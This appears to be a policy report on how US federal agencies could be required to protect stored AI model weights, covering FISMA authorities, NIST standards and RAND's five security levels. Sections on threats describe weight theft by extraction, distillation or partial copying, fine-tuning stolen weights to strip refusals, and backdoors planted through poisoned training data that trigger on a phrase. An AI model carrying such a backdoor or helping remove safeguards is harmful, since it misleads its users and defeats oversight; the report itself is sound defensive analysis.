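# Mandating security methods for federal agencies that build or house large AI models

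## Which agencies hold large AI models, and who can give them orders

US government agencies use large AI models for scientific research, intelligence work and cyber defence. Some agencies only send questions to a model that a company runs on its own computers. Others keep a model on government machines, or on machines that a contractor runs for them, and the government then has to protect it. A security mandate is a binding instruction on what an agency must do, or what it must achieve, to keep a model safe. Congress and the President can issue one, as can several officials below the President, each of whom has authority over only some federal systems.

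The main thing to protect is the file that holds a model's weights. A large language model consists of these weights, which are billions of numerical settings, and a fairly short program that applies them to the user's text. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. This takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but the finished weights fit on a few ordinary disks. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can also train it further (called fine-tuning), for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

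The harm from a theft would depend on the model. In its technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that Fable has safeguards and Mythos does not, and that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards also exists from the training process. Biology experts who worked through weapons scenarios, generally with a helpful-only version, gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among the protections that keep the chemical and biological risk low, along with filters that check the model's use in real time. The filters are separate from the weights, so a thief could run the weights elsewhere without them.

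### How an agency comes to hold a model

An agency may build a model itself, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one on its own data. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, says the Energy Department's laboratories operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and use them for AI research. This is good evidence that the laboratories could train a large model, but weaker evidence that any of them now guards one it built. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power, but a model can reproduce passages from its training data, so an agency that fine-tunes a model on secret reports has to treat the new weights as secret too.

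An agency may also run a copy of somebody else's model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network a few months earlier. Running the model there requires storing its weights there. o3 is now an old model, but official interest in the arrangement has grown. Horizon, citing press reports, describes a newer effort by the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command to study how to put leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems.

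Open-weight models are easier to obtain because anyone may download the weights, and an agency needs no contract with the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models this way. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined a DeepSeek model and found it behind in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

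The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the best example of an agency that receives models before their release. It is a testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. To let testers see a model's full capabilities, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the versions a thief would want most.

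NIST does not state whether developers hand over the weights or only let the evaluators query a model that stays on the company's machines. If CAISI receives the weights, it has to guard them, and a rule about how agencies store weights would apply to it. Otherwise, CAISI only has to protect the test results and whatever else the developer has disclosed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which may suggest that a copy of the model is placed inside them, but this is an inference.

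The government is likely to receive more material of this kind. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the White House also wants an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British government's testers see them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

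Outsiders cannot check what security terms go with these reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it a month later. The White House then declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

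An agency can have permission to use a model without holding a copy of it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in mid-2026 the government allowed Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. An agency on that list that uses the model over a network does not hold the weights, so it cannot lose them, but it may well send the model documents that need protection.

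### Theft, tampering and loss of service

The general statute on federal information security is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. It defines information security by the aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a model's weights, the corresponding harms are theft, tampering and loss of service.

Agencies have to prevent the theft of model weights because they cannot undo it. A thief takes a copy, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Unlike a stolen password, which an agency can change as soon as it discovers the theft, a stolen model cannot be recalled and stays useful to the thief until better models make it obsolete.

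Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the data used to train it, so that it behaves differently from the model the agency approved. A crude change can make the model useless. A more worrying change is a backdoor, which lets the model answer normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then makes it give a false answer or leak what it has seen. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of weights, so an agency may run an altered model for a long time without suspecting it.

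Loss of service is the most familiar of these harms. An attacker can delete the weights, encrypt them for ransom, or flood the system with requests until nobody else can use it. Spare copies help against deletion and ransom but give a thief more places to steal from, so an agency with a secret model has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of loss.

That conflict disappears with an open-weight model. The weights are already public, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them, and the agency can keep as many copies as it likes. But the copy the agency runs can still be altered, and a clean public version doesn't protect an employee who relies on the altered one. An attacker can also still take the service down. An open-weight model therefore needs protection only against tampering and loss of service, and a mandate that imposed strict secrecy on every set of weights would spend money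 hiding some that anyone can download. This holds only for the weights as published. If an agency fine-tunes them on its own data, the resulting model is not public, and theft is again a harm.

### Who can bind whom

None of FISMA's central provisions mentions AI. They apply to information that an agency collects or maintains and to the systems it uses, and model weights stored on an agency's disks are information in any ordinary sense of the word. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, Congress last amended that section, which assigns most of the powers, in January 2021, more than four years before o3 arrived at Los Alamos.

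The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets policy for civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the defence of their networks and can issue binding operational directives, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes as a "compulsory direction to an agency". Other authorities oversee military, intelligence and classified systems.

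| Who gives the order | What the order reaches | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Ordinary systems of civilian agencies | 44 U.S.C. 3553(a) |
| CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Ordinary systems of civilian agencies | 44 U.S.C. 3553(b) and (h) |
| Secretary of Defense | Systems run by or for the Department of Defense whose compromise would have a debilitating impact on its mission | 44 U.S.C. 3553(e)(2) |
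| Director of National Intelligence | Systems run by or for the intelligence community whose compromise would have a debilitating impact on an intelligence agency's mission | 44 U.S.C. 3553(e)(3) |
| Head of the agency | National security systems that the agency operates or controls | 44 U.S.C. 3557 |
| President | All executive agencies, including CISA in its use of the powers above | 44 U.S.C. 3553(g) and 3557(2); authority over the executive branch |
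| Congress | All agencies | New legislation |

The boundaries in this table depend more on the system than on the agency. A national security system is one used for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or certain missions that depend on it directly, or one that classification rules protect at all times. Many civilian departments have such systems. If CISA ordered civilian agencies to encrypt all stored weights, the order would cover a model on the Energy Department's ordinary office network. It would almost certainly not cover o3 on Venado, because a supercomputer on a classified network fits the definition of a national security system, and CISA's powers under the U.S. Code don't extend to those. OMB could do little more, since for such systems it retains only oversight of compliance and an annual report to Congress.

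Authority over security could likewise shift during a single CAISI evaluation. While CAISI's staff examine a model on NIST's ordinary computers, CISA can direct how they protect it. If they move to a classified environment, responsibility passes to the head of whichever agency operates or controls that environment.

FISMA covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency as well as those the agency runs itself, so an agency keeps its duties when it hires a company to house the model.

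The U.S. Code's *National security systems* requires the agency heads responsible for these systems to follow standards issued "as directed by the President". The President has named the Director of the NSA as National Manager for these systems. In 2022, Congress required intelligence agencies to meet the National Manager's minimum requirements by set deadlines. It also let the head of an intelligence agency exempt a system, provided that the exemption follows the National Manager's procedures and that Congress receives an annual account of all exemptions and the reasons for them.

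Only the President and Congress can set requirements for every kind of executive branch system. Even the President tends to act through the bodies responsible for each kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 gave separate cybersecurity tasks to the committee for national security systems, to the Department of Defense for its own systems, and to CISA for civilian systems. Presidential orders are also easy to undo. President Biden issued his main order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it on his first day in office.

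A statute is harder to pass and repeal, and it can be as specific as Congress likes. In December 2022 Congress gave OMB 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove a single app, TikTok, from their devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. In principle, Congress could pass a similar statute on how agencies store model weights.

### Rules about methods, results and risks

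Whoever gives the order also has to decide how much to leave to the agency. A prescriptive rule names the method, such as keeping all model weights encrypted whenever they are not in use, with the keys in a separate hardware device. An inspector can check compliance quickly, but the agency has no say in whether the method is the best use of its money.

A performance-based rule specifies a result and lets each agency choose how to achieve it. It might require that no single employee, and no outsider with a single employee's password, can copy a complete set of weights. One agency could comply by requiring two people to approve every transfer, and another by making the connection out of the building too slow for so large a file. The difficulty shifts to the inspector, who has to establish that no one can copy the weights in the prohibited way, usually by paying skilled people to try.

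A risk-based rule scales protection to the harm that a theft or failure would do. For model weights, it would require much more protection for an unreleased model without safeguards than for an unmodified open-weight model that summarises public comments. FISMA takes this approach by calling for protections "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm", a phrase Congress used for both ordinary systems and national security systems. An advantage of this wording is that it can cover a technology nobody had in mind in 2014. But it depends on somebody's estimate of the harm, and people who use a model every day as an office tool may not think of it as something a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

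## Security methods that could be required: RAND's five levels for model weights

A rule on protecting model weights has to specify which attackers the protection should stop, because measures that stop a casual hacker may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system should withstand at each level. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote the report mainly for companies developing the most capable models, and later work builds on its scale.

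| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights; a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys for logging in; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies; narrow interfaces; an insider-threat programme |
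| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware caps on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for the most secret intelligence |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. Strong attackers keep a stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, so a defender has to expect some layers to fail without warning.

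### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers relied chiefly on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31), including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the great majority of these. RAND included a few because several experts told the researchers of cases that are not public.

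The experts then estimated each kind of attacker's chance of success by each route against an average technology company with SL1 security. They put the chance of succeeding by bribing an employee at no more than 20 percent for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 60 to 80 percent for the crime syndicates and other attackers in the SL3 group, and over 80 percent for a state's top-priority operation. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding by the route the measure blocks, which is why programmes against insider threats first appear at SL3.

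These percentages pool the judgements of experts, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A rule requiring SL2 would therefore have broad expert support, but one requiring SL5 would depend on disputed estimates.

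RAND offers the levels as a way for security teams to compare what they do with what experts would expect, and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The levels also deal only with theft, so an agency that met every SL4 requirement might still run a model that somebody had altered.

### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the tools would exist before anyone urgently needed them. In the web version, the think tank IFP, which published the proposal, suggests that government agencies could apply these tools to systems they receive from AI companies,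 and that adoption could be compulsory.

Nevo also expects AI models to make weaker attackers more dangerous. If he is right, RAND's 2024 estimates are already too low for criminal groups, and somebody would need to redo them every year or two to support a rule tied to a security level.

AI companies do not publish which security level they have reached, so their progress is uncertain. In *Security*, a talk on the security of data centres and model weights, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The task force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025 with engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably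 be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The task force published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers the research, software, inputs and outputs around the weights as well as the weights themselves, and it addresses tampering and loss of service as well as theft. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

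Much of the draft is modeled on security measures the government already has. Its vetting scheme is the nearest private equivalent to security clearances, its building rules come from the government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and it recommends NSA-certified encryption devices if a company can get them. A federal agency with a classified computing centre may therefore be closer to SL5 in staff vetting and building security than the company that trained the model. It has no advantage in chips, because it buys the same ones as everyone else.

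### Fewer copies and narrower access

Theft is easier when nobody knows how many copies of a model exist. At SL2, RAND recommends that an organisation keep weights only on servers, not laptops, and either block stray copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, it allows only a few centrally managed locations, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. Encryption protects the stored weights as long as the keys are kept in a separate key management system. But a server must decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls an approved server can still reach them.

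Most people who use a model never need to see its weights. A narrow interface lets them send and receive text but has no command for reading the weights. RAND suggests adding two functions for researchers who need to fine-tune a model. One runs numbers forward through the model and returns the last layer's output. The other sends correction signals backward through the model, as training requires.

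Such interfaces are hard to design well. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. A researcher who can choose any formula for scoring the model's answers can also extract the weights. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings generally need full access, so a strict rule would bar them or confine them to an isolated room. A narrow interface also does little against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on a large number of the original's answers. To counter distillation, RAND relies on limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns, but it considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

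RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 figures are 100 people with capped access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read even if an attacker controls its operating system. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the sealed area has the key. The sealed area runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and this code releases the model's answer but not the weights. Before sending any weights, their owner can demand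 cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and software, which is called attestation.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips. By March 2026 the chips still fell short of what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's ordinary processor, when the AI chip should control it, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Current products also do not stop an attacker from leaking the weights by combining several permitted operations. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the dependence on the ordinary processor and checks the sequence of operations, but it is not a commercial product.

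The gap in physical protection probably matters less to an agency with its own guarded server room than to a company that rents data center space. It would still matter if one of the agency's own technicians stole the weights.

For SL5, RAND calls for a stronger safeguard, a tamper-proof device that stores the weights permanently and has no way to release them. The device would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning. Banks and certificate authorities already guard cryptographic keys in similar devices, but RAND knew of none built for AI models.

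### Caps on outgoing data

A large model's size helps the defender because the file takes time to copy. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (eight bits), would take up 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days.

A thief may not need the whole file of model weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that 4 bits per weight are enough, because models compressed that far still work reasonably well. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, only some of which are used for any given word. RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model's weights might yield dangerous capabilities.

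| Outgoing speed | Whole file | 4 bits per weight | A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together release no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year, which for this model is the slowest speed in the table. RAND says that choosing the right percentage needs more research. The limit has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry more data, so that an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it. A physical limit this low works even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a cap of 1 megabit per second only gives the agency a few weeks or months to notice.

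How much a cap on outgoing data hampers legitimate users depends on what they do. RAND estimates that a person can read no more than about 100 bits per second, so a cap of 1 megabit per second is enough for 10,000 people reading answers at once, and a cap of 12.7 kilobits per second is enough for 127. An office that uses the model for questions and answers might hardly notice the looser cap, but a team whose model writes software or processes data would notice either one, because the model produces text much faster than anyone reads. A 10-megabyte data file would take 80 seconds to leave at 1 megabit per second and an hour and three-quarters at the slower speed. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing data-heavy work inside the protected area and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer goes out. To move the model itself to another site, staff would have to carry encrypted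 disks.

This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view can be right for different models. An agency that fine-tunes a small model of 8 billion parameters has a file of 64 billion bits, which could be copied out in under 18 hours at 1 megabit per second. Limiting the outflow to 5 percent of the file a year would mean a cap of about 100 bits per second, enough for a single reader. One speed limit for every agency would therefore be far too loose for small models, and a percentage limit would make them almost unusable. Caps suit very large models, but small secret ones need some other protection.

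### Insiders, isolated networks and hardware

A cap on the network does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk. RAND's insider-threat programme for SL3 includes background checks, repeat screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and training for colleagues in what to report. In a Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. Colleagues' reports are valuable, but they evidently cannot be the only defence.

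Two-person approval stops a single bribed or blackmailed employee from acting alone. It fails if the two approvers collude or an attacker controls both their accounts. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues recommend having two fully vetted people present at all times in rooms with access to the weights, and they doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a state. Security clearances give agencies a better starting point, though RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

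At SL5, RAND would keep training and much of the research on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. RAND would let no more than 50 gigabytes leave the network each month, after several people had reviewed the material. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model's whole file could leave in 20 months, so the reviewers matter at least as much as the limit. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a building whose walls block radio signals, because computers give off faint emissions from which an eavesdropper can reconstruct data.

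Agencies know how to work on isolated networks, as o3's installation on a classified network at Los Alamos illustrates. But attackers have repeatedly got malicious software into such networks on portable drives, and new equipment may arrive already compromised. Isolation also cuts off users elsewhere and slows repairs, because engineers cannot connect from outside. RAND accepts both drawbacks for SL5 and would leave the system down rather than break the security rules to fix it. For agencies with several sites, Thiergart and colleagues would link the sites through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, but they are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

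All of these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Somebody who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a hidden way around every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues would have buyers test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chip refuses unsigned code. They also recommend X-rays and electrical tests for critical parts. These checks can catch counterfeits and missing features, but they cannot prove that an untested chip has no hidden additions. RAND would require audits of the internal code of all hardware at SL4, and it singled out network cards and AI processors as a particularly large gap.

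### Tampered weights and poisoned data

The basic defence against tampering is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint of the approved weights, and the agency recomputes it each time it loads the model. The check takes little computing power and works equally well for open-weight models.

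A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one somebody approved, so it will not reveal a backdoor planted before approval. An agency that fine-tunes a model has to record a new fingerprint after each round of training and guard that record, because an attacker who can replace both the weights and the fingerprint will go unnoticed.

Training data is harder to secure. An attacker can plant a backdoor by placing examples in a public dataset and waiting for somebody to train on them. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until software had scanned it and people had reviewed anything it flagged. They concede that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Staging still gives the agency a record of where its data came from and a chance to catch cruder attacks.

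### The Pentagon's guide

The Department of Defense's guide to securing AI systems, the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, covers many of the same measures. Its second version (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, meaning computers, storage and networks. An appendix lists security controls, which are numbered requirements from a federal catalogue, for each stage of a system's life, and marks each as relevant to the infrastructure, the model or both. For example, control of physical access applies to the infrastructure, checks on a component's origin apply to the model, and integrity checks and two-person approval of changes apply to both.

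Under this division, only the infrastructure needs its own authorization to operate, which is a senior official's signed decision to accept the remaining risk. Staff assess the model and add the evidence to the infrastructure's file, so an agency can usually add a model to an approved system without restarting the approval process, unless the official decides that the risk has changed.

DoD lets the people responsible for each system choose what is "appropriate and feasible" from these lists. They must document departures from the normal baseline and track any remaining risk. This makes the guide much less prescriptive than the draft SL5 standard, although both use the same family of controls. Many federal controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as which actions need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues fill in several of these blanks for AI, and NIST is preparing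 its own adaptations of the catalogue for AI systems.

The two documents differ most over outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues turn the control on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, into a physical cap on outgoing data. DoD lists model extraction and theft of intellectual property among the threats, but its appendix omits that control and relies on more general ones for guarding a network's boundary. An official could apply every control in the appendix without limiting the speed of an approved connection.

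### What a rule could require now

The SL1 and SL2 measures could be written into a rule now. Few experts would object if an authority required encrypted storage with separately held keys, a register of every copy, hardware keys for logging in and regular outside penetration tests. Any competent agency could also check the fingerprints of weights, require two people to approve new copies and give ordinary users text-only access. Inspectors can verify most of these measures from records and settings.

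A list of required methods would have to be fairly broad. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so an agency with excellent encryption but no staff vetting would still be easy to steal from. RAND also warns that a very detailed list can distract an organisation from its particular needs, and that an organisation can follow a very flexible list and still be insecure.

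Isolated networks and security clearances are well established in government, but they are expensive and inconvenient, so it would make sense to reserve them for models whose theft would do serious harm. The equipment for capping outgoing data is simple, but nobody has established the right limit. A rule could require a cap for very large secret models and have each agency justify the number it chooses. RAND lists confidential computing with the condition "when available", and a rule could likewise require agencies to turn it on where their chips support it.

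The remaining methods need research before they can be required. Nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned training data, audit an AI chip completely or buy the tamper-proof device that RAND has in mind for SL5. If a rule required these now, agencies could respond only with waivers or paperwork. In the meantime, a rule could reasonably require agencies to stage outside data and test samples of new chips.

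## The general information security law and NIST's compulsory standards

A civilian agency that hosts a model on an ordinary system must already follow a security process that dates from the early 2000s. The agency rates the harm a breach would do and adopts the matching set of security controls. After adjusting the controls and checking that they work, it asks a senior official to decide whether the system may run. The law requires every step, but the agency decides the outcome of most of them.

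FISMA makes the head of each agency responsible for information security protection in proportion to the risk and the harm (*§ 3554. Federal agency responsibilities*, official text on govinfo). The section does not require the agency head to encrypt anything or to limit who can copy a file.

Another statute, 40 U.S.C. 11331, imposes more specific obligations. According to the text on govinfo, the Secretary of Commerce prescribes standards for federal systems based on NIST's work and makes them "compulsory and binding" to the extent the Secretary finds necessary. NIST publishes them as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). The President may reject or change a standard but cannot delegate that power, according to PolicyRisk's *§11331 Responsibilities for Federal Information Systems Standards*. An agency head cannot waive a compulsory standard. The statutory notes on Justia show that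 an earlier version of the law let the Secretary waive compulsory standards in writing, but FISMA contains no such provision.

NIST also writes guidelines, called Special Publications (SP), which explain how to carry out the work. OMB's Circular A-130, the main White House policy on federal information, requires agencies to apply the guidelines but gives them latitude in how they do it. Two agencies can therefore comply with the same guideline but have different protections. A guideline has more force when a compulsory standard refers to it, as is the case with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

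### Rating a store of model weights

The process starts with FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). For each type of information, the agency rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The rating is low if the effect on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Severe or catastrophic effects include the loss of the agency's ability to perform one of its primary functions, major financial loss, and deaths.

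The rating measures the size of the potential harm and leaves out its probability, according to NIST's 2008 guide to the process, SP 800-60. An official therefore cannot justify a low rating for model weights by pointing to a well-guarded building. The guide lists information types and suggested ratings by government function, such as economic development. Model weights can serve almost any function, so an agency would probably have to define its own type, which the guide allows, and rate it directly from the definitions in FIPS 199.

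Three invented cases illustrate how this might go.

| What the agency stores | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unmodified open-weight model that summarises public comments | Not applicable | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| A model fine-tuned on files about contracts not yet open for bids | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| An unreleased model without safeguards, held for testing | Moderate or high | Moderate | Low | Moderate or high |

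For the open-weight model, the agency can follow NIST's example of a public website, where disclosure is harmless but false information is not. Staff who relied on distorted summaries might make a bad rule, but during an outage they would only have to read the comments themselves. The ratings for the fine-tuned model match those in NIST's example of sensitive contract information. That model's weights should rate at least as high as the files it was trained on, because it may repeat their contents.

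Tampering with the unreleased model would spoil an evaluation, and an outage would delay one. The rating for theft is much harder to settle, and the overall level depends on it, because a system's overall level is the highest of its ratings, which NIST calls the high water mark.

The high water mark is easy to apply, but it can require controls that a system does not need. Suppose an agency used the open-weight model to help control the power supply of a military base. NIST's example of such a control system has a high rating for integrity and availability, so the agency would start from the strictest set of controls. That set includes some controls meant to keep information secret, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

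### Whether the rating captures harm to the nation

FIPS 199 defines harm by its effect on the agency's operations and assets and on individuals. An agency whose weights are stolen can keep operating. The financial loss falls mainly on the developer, and a foreign state's gain in military or cyber capability hurts the country far more than it hurts the agency. An official who read the definitions narrowly could therefore defend a moderate rating for the unreleased model.

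There is a good case for a high rating too. The word "individuals" isn't limited to the agency's staff or the people it serves, so a theft that could be expected to lead to deaths anywhere would qualify. But officials could disagree about whether to expect deaths. The biology experts in Anthropic's tests found that a version without safeguards saved them meaningful time, which isn't enough by itself to show that a theft could be expected to lead to loss of life. FIPS 199 also tells agencies in one sentence to apply the definitions in the context of "the overall national interest", but it gives no test for that interest, and none of its examples of a high effect concerns the nation as a whole.

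CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, could reach a high rating for a different reason. It depends on developers who volunteer their unreleased models. If a model leaked from a government computer, developers might well stop volunteering them, and CAISI could no longer perform a primary function, which the standard lists as an example of severe harm. An agency that ran a copy of the same model as an office assistant could not make that argument. The two agencies could therefore give identical weights different ratings while both complying with the standard.

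FIPS 199 allows an agency to count harm to the nation but doesn't reliably make it do so. The 2016 revision of Circular A-130 goes further by requiring the official who authorises a system to accept the risk to other organisations and the nation too. But by the time a system reaches that official, the FIPS 199 rating has already determined which controls the agency started from.

NIST could reduce the disagreement with fairly little effort by adding unreleased model weights to its catalogue of information types, with a suggested rating of high for confidentiality. An agency that lowered the rating would then have to document its reasons. NIST is already revising the catalogue. Its January 2024 working draft, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories*, has a new list of information types but no suggested ratings yet.

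Even a high rating gives little information about the attacker. High is the top of the scale, so a system whose failure might kill one person gets the same rating as a model that might help somebody kill thousands. FIPS 199 has no equivalent of RAND's security levels, which distinguish a criminal gang from a state's top-priority operation. NIST advises agencies to add controls after studying the threats to a particular system, but each agency decides how much to add to protect against a foreign intelligence service.

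### Choosing and adjusting the controls

Once the agency has an overall level, it turns to FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006). The standard sets requirements in 17 areas, from access control to the trustworthiness of staff. Most describe a result the agency must achieve, such as limiting access to authorised users and to the "types of transactions and functions" they may exercise. A text-only interface to a model would be one good way to meet that requirement. The agency must also monitor and control communications at the system's outer boundary, but the standard sets no numerical limit on how much data may cross it.

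The agency meets these requirements with controls from SP 800-53. The catalogue comes with three baselines, or starting sets, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. FIPS 200 requires the agency to use every control in the baseline for the system's impact level unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception. The agency must also use the latest version of the catalogue and has up to a year to adopt changes.

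An agency gets most of its freedom from tailoring the controls. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes what tailoring consists of. An agency can decide that a control does not apply to a particular part of the system. It can also use a substitute, such as monitoring a server's network traffic when monitoring software would not run on the server itself. It also fills in the values that the controls leave blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. Senior officials of the same agency approve the result, which is recorded in the system's security plan.

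For example, an agency that stores model weights in a system rated moderate could implement every control in its baseline without capping outgoing data, because the moderate baseline does not include the control on preventing exfiltration. The agency would be free to add a cap, and a careful agency with a secret model would do so.

### Assessment and authorization to operate

Next, assessors test whether the controls are set up correctly, operate as intended and produce the result the agency wanted. If the assessors find deficiencies, the agency must write a plan to correct them.

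A senior official then reads the evidence and decides whether to sign an authorization to operate. The law requires someone to make this decision but does not limit how much risk the official may accept. The official can authorize a system that has known weaknesses and a plan to fix them later, or refuse one that meets every requirement on paper.

The agency official who approves a system knows what it is for and can weigh a security flaw against the harm of doing without the system. A named person is also answerable for the choice. But the arrangement works best when the agency would suffer most of the damage from a bad decision. If a model is stolen, much of the damage falls on the developer and the public, while the agency gets all the benefit of having the model in service sooner. The official can still approve the system without the agreement of anyone outside the agency.

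After the decision, the agency has to keep monitoring the controls, and NIST recommends that it revisit the rating at least every three years or after a significant change. AI models can improve a lot in three years. If an agency replaces a model with a much more capable one on the same servers, it would be wise to treat the replacement as a significant change, because a theft might do more harm even though the rest of the system is the same.

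### Validated encryption: a prescribed method and its delays

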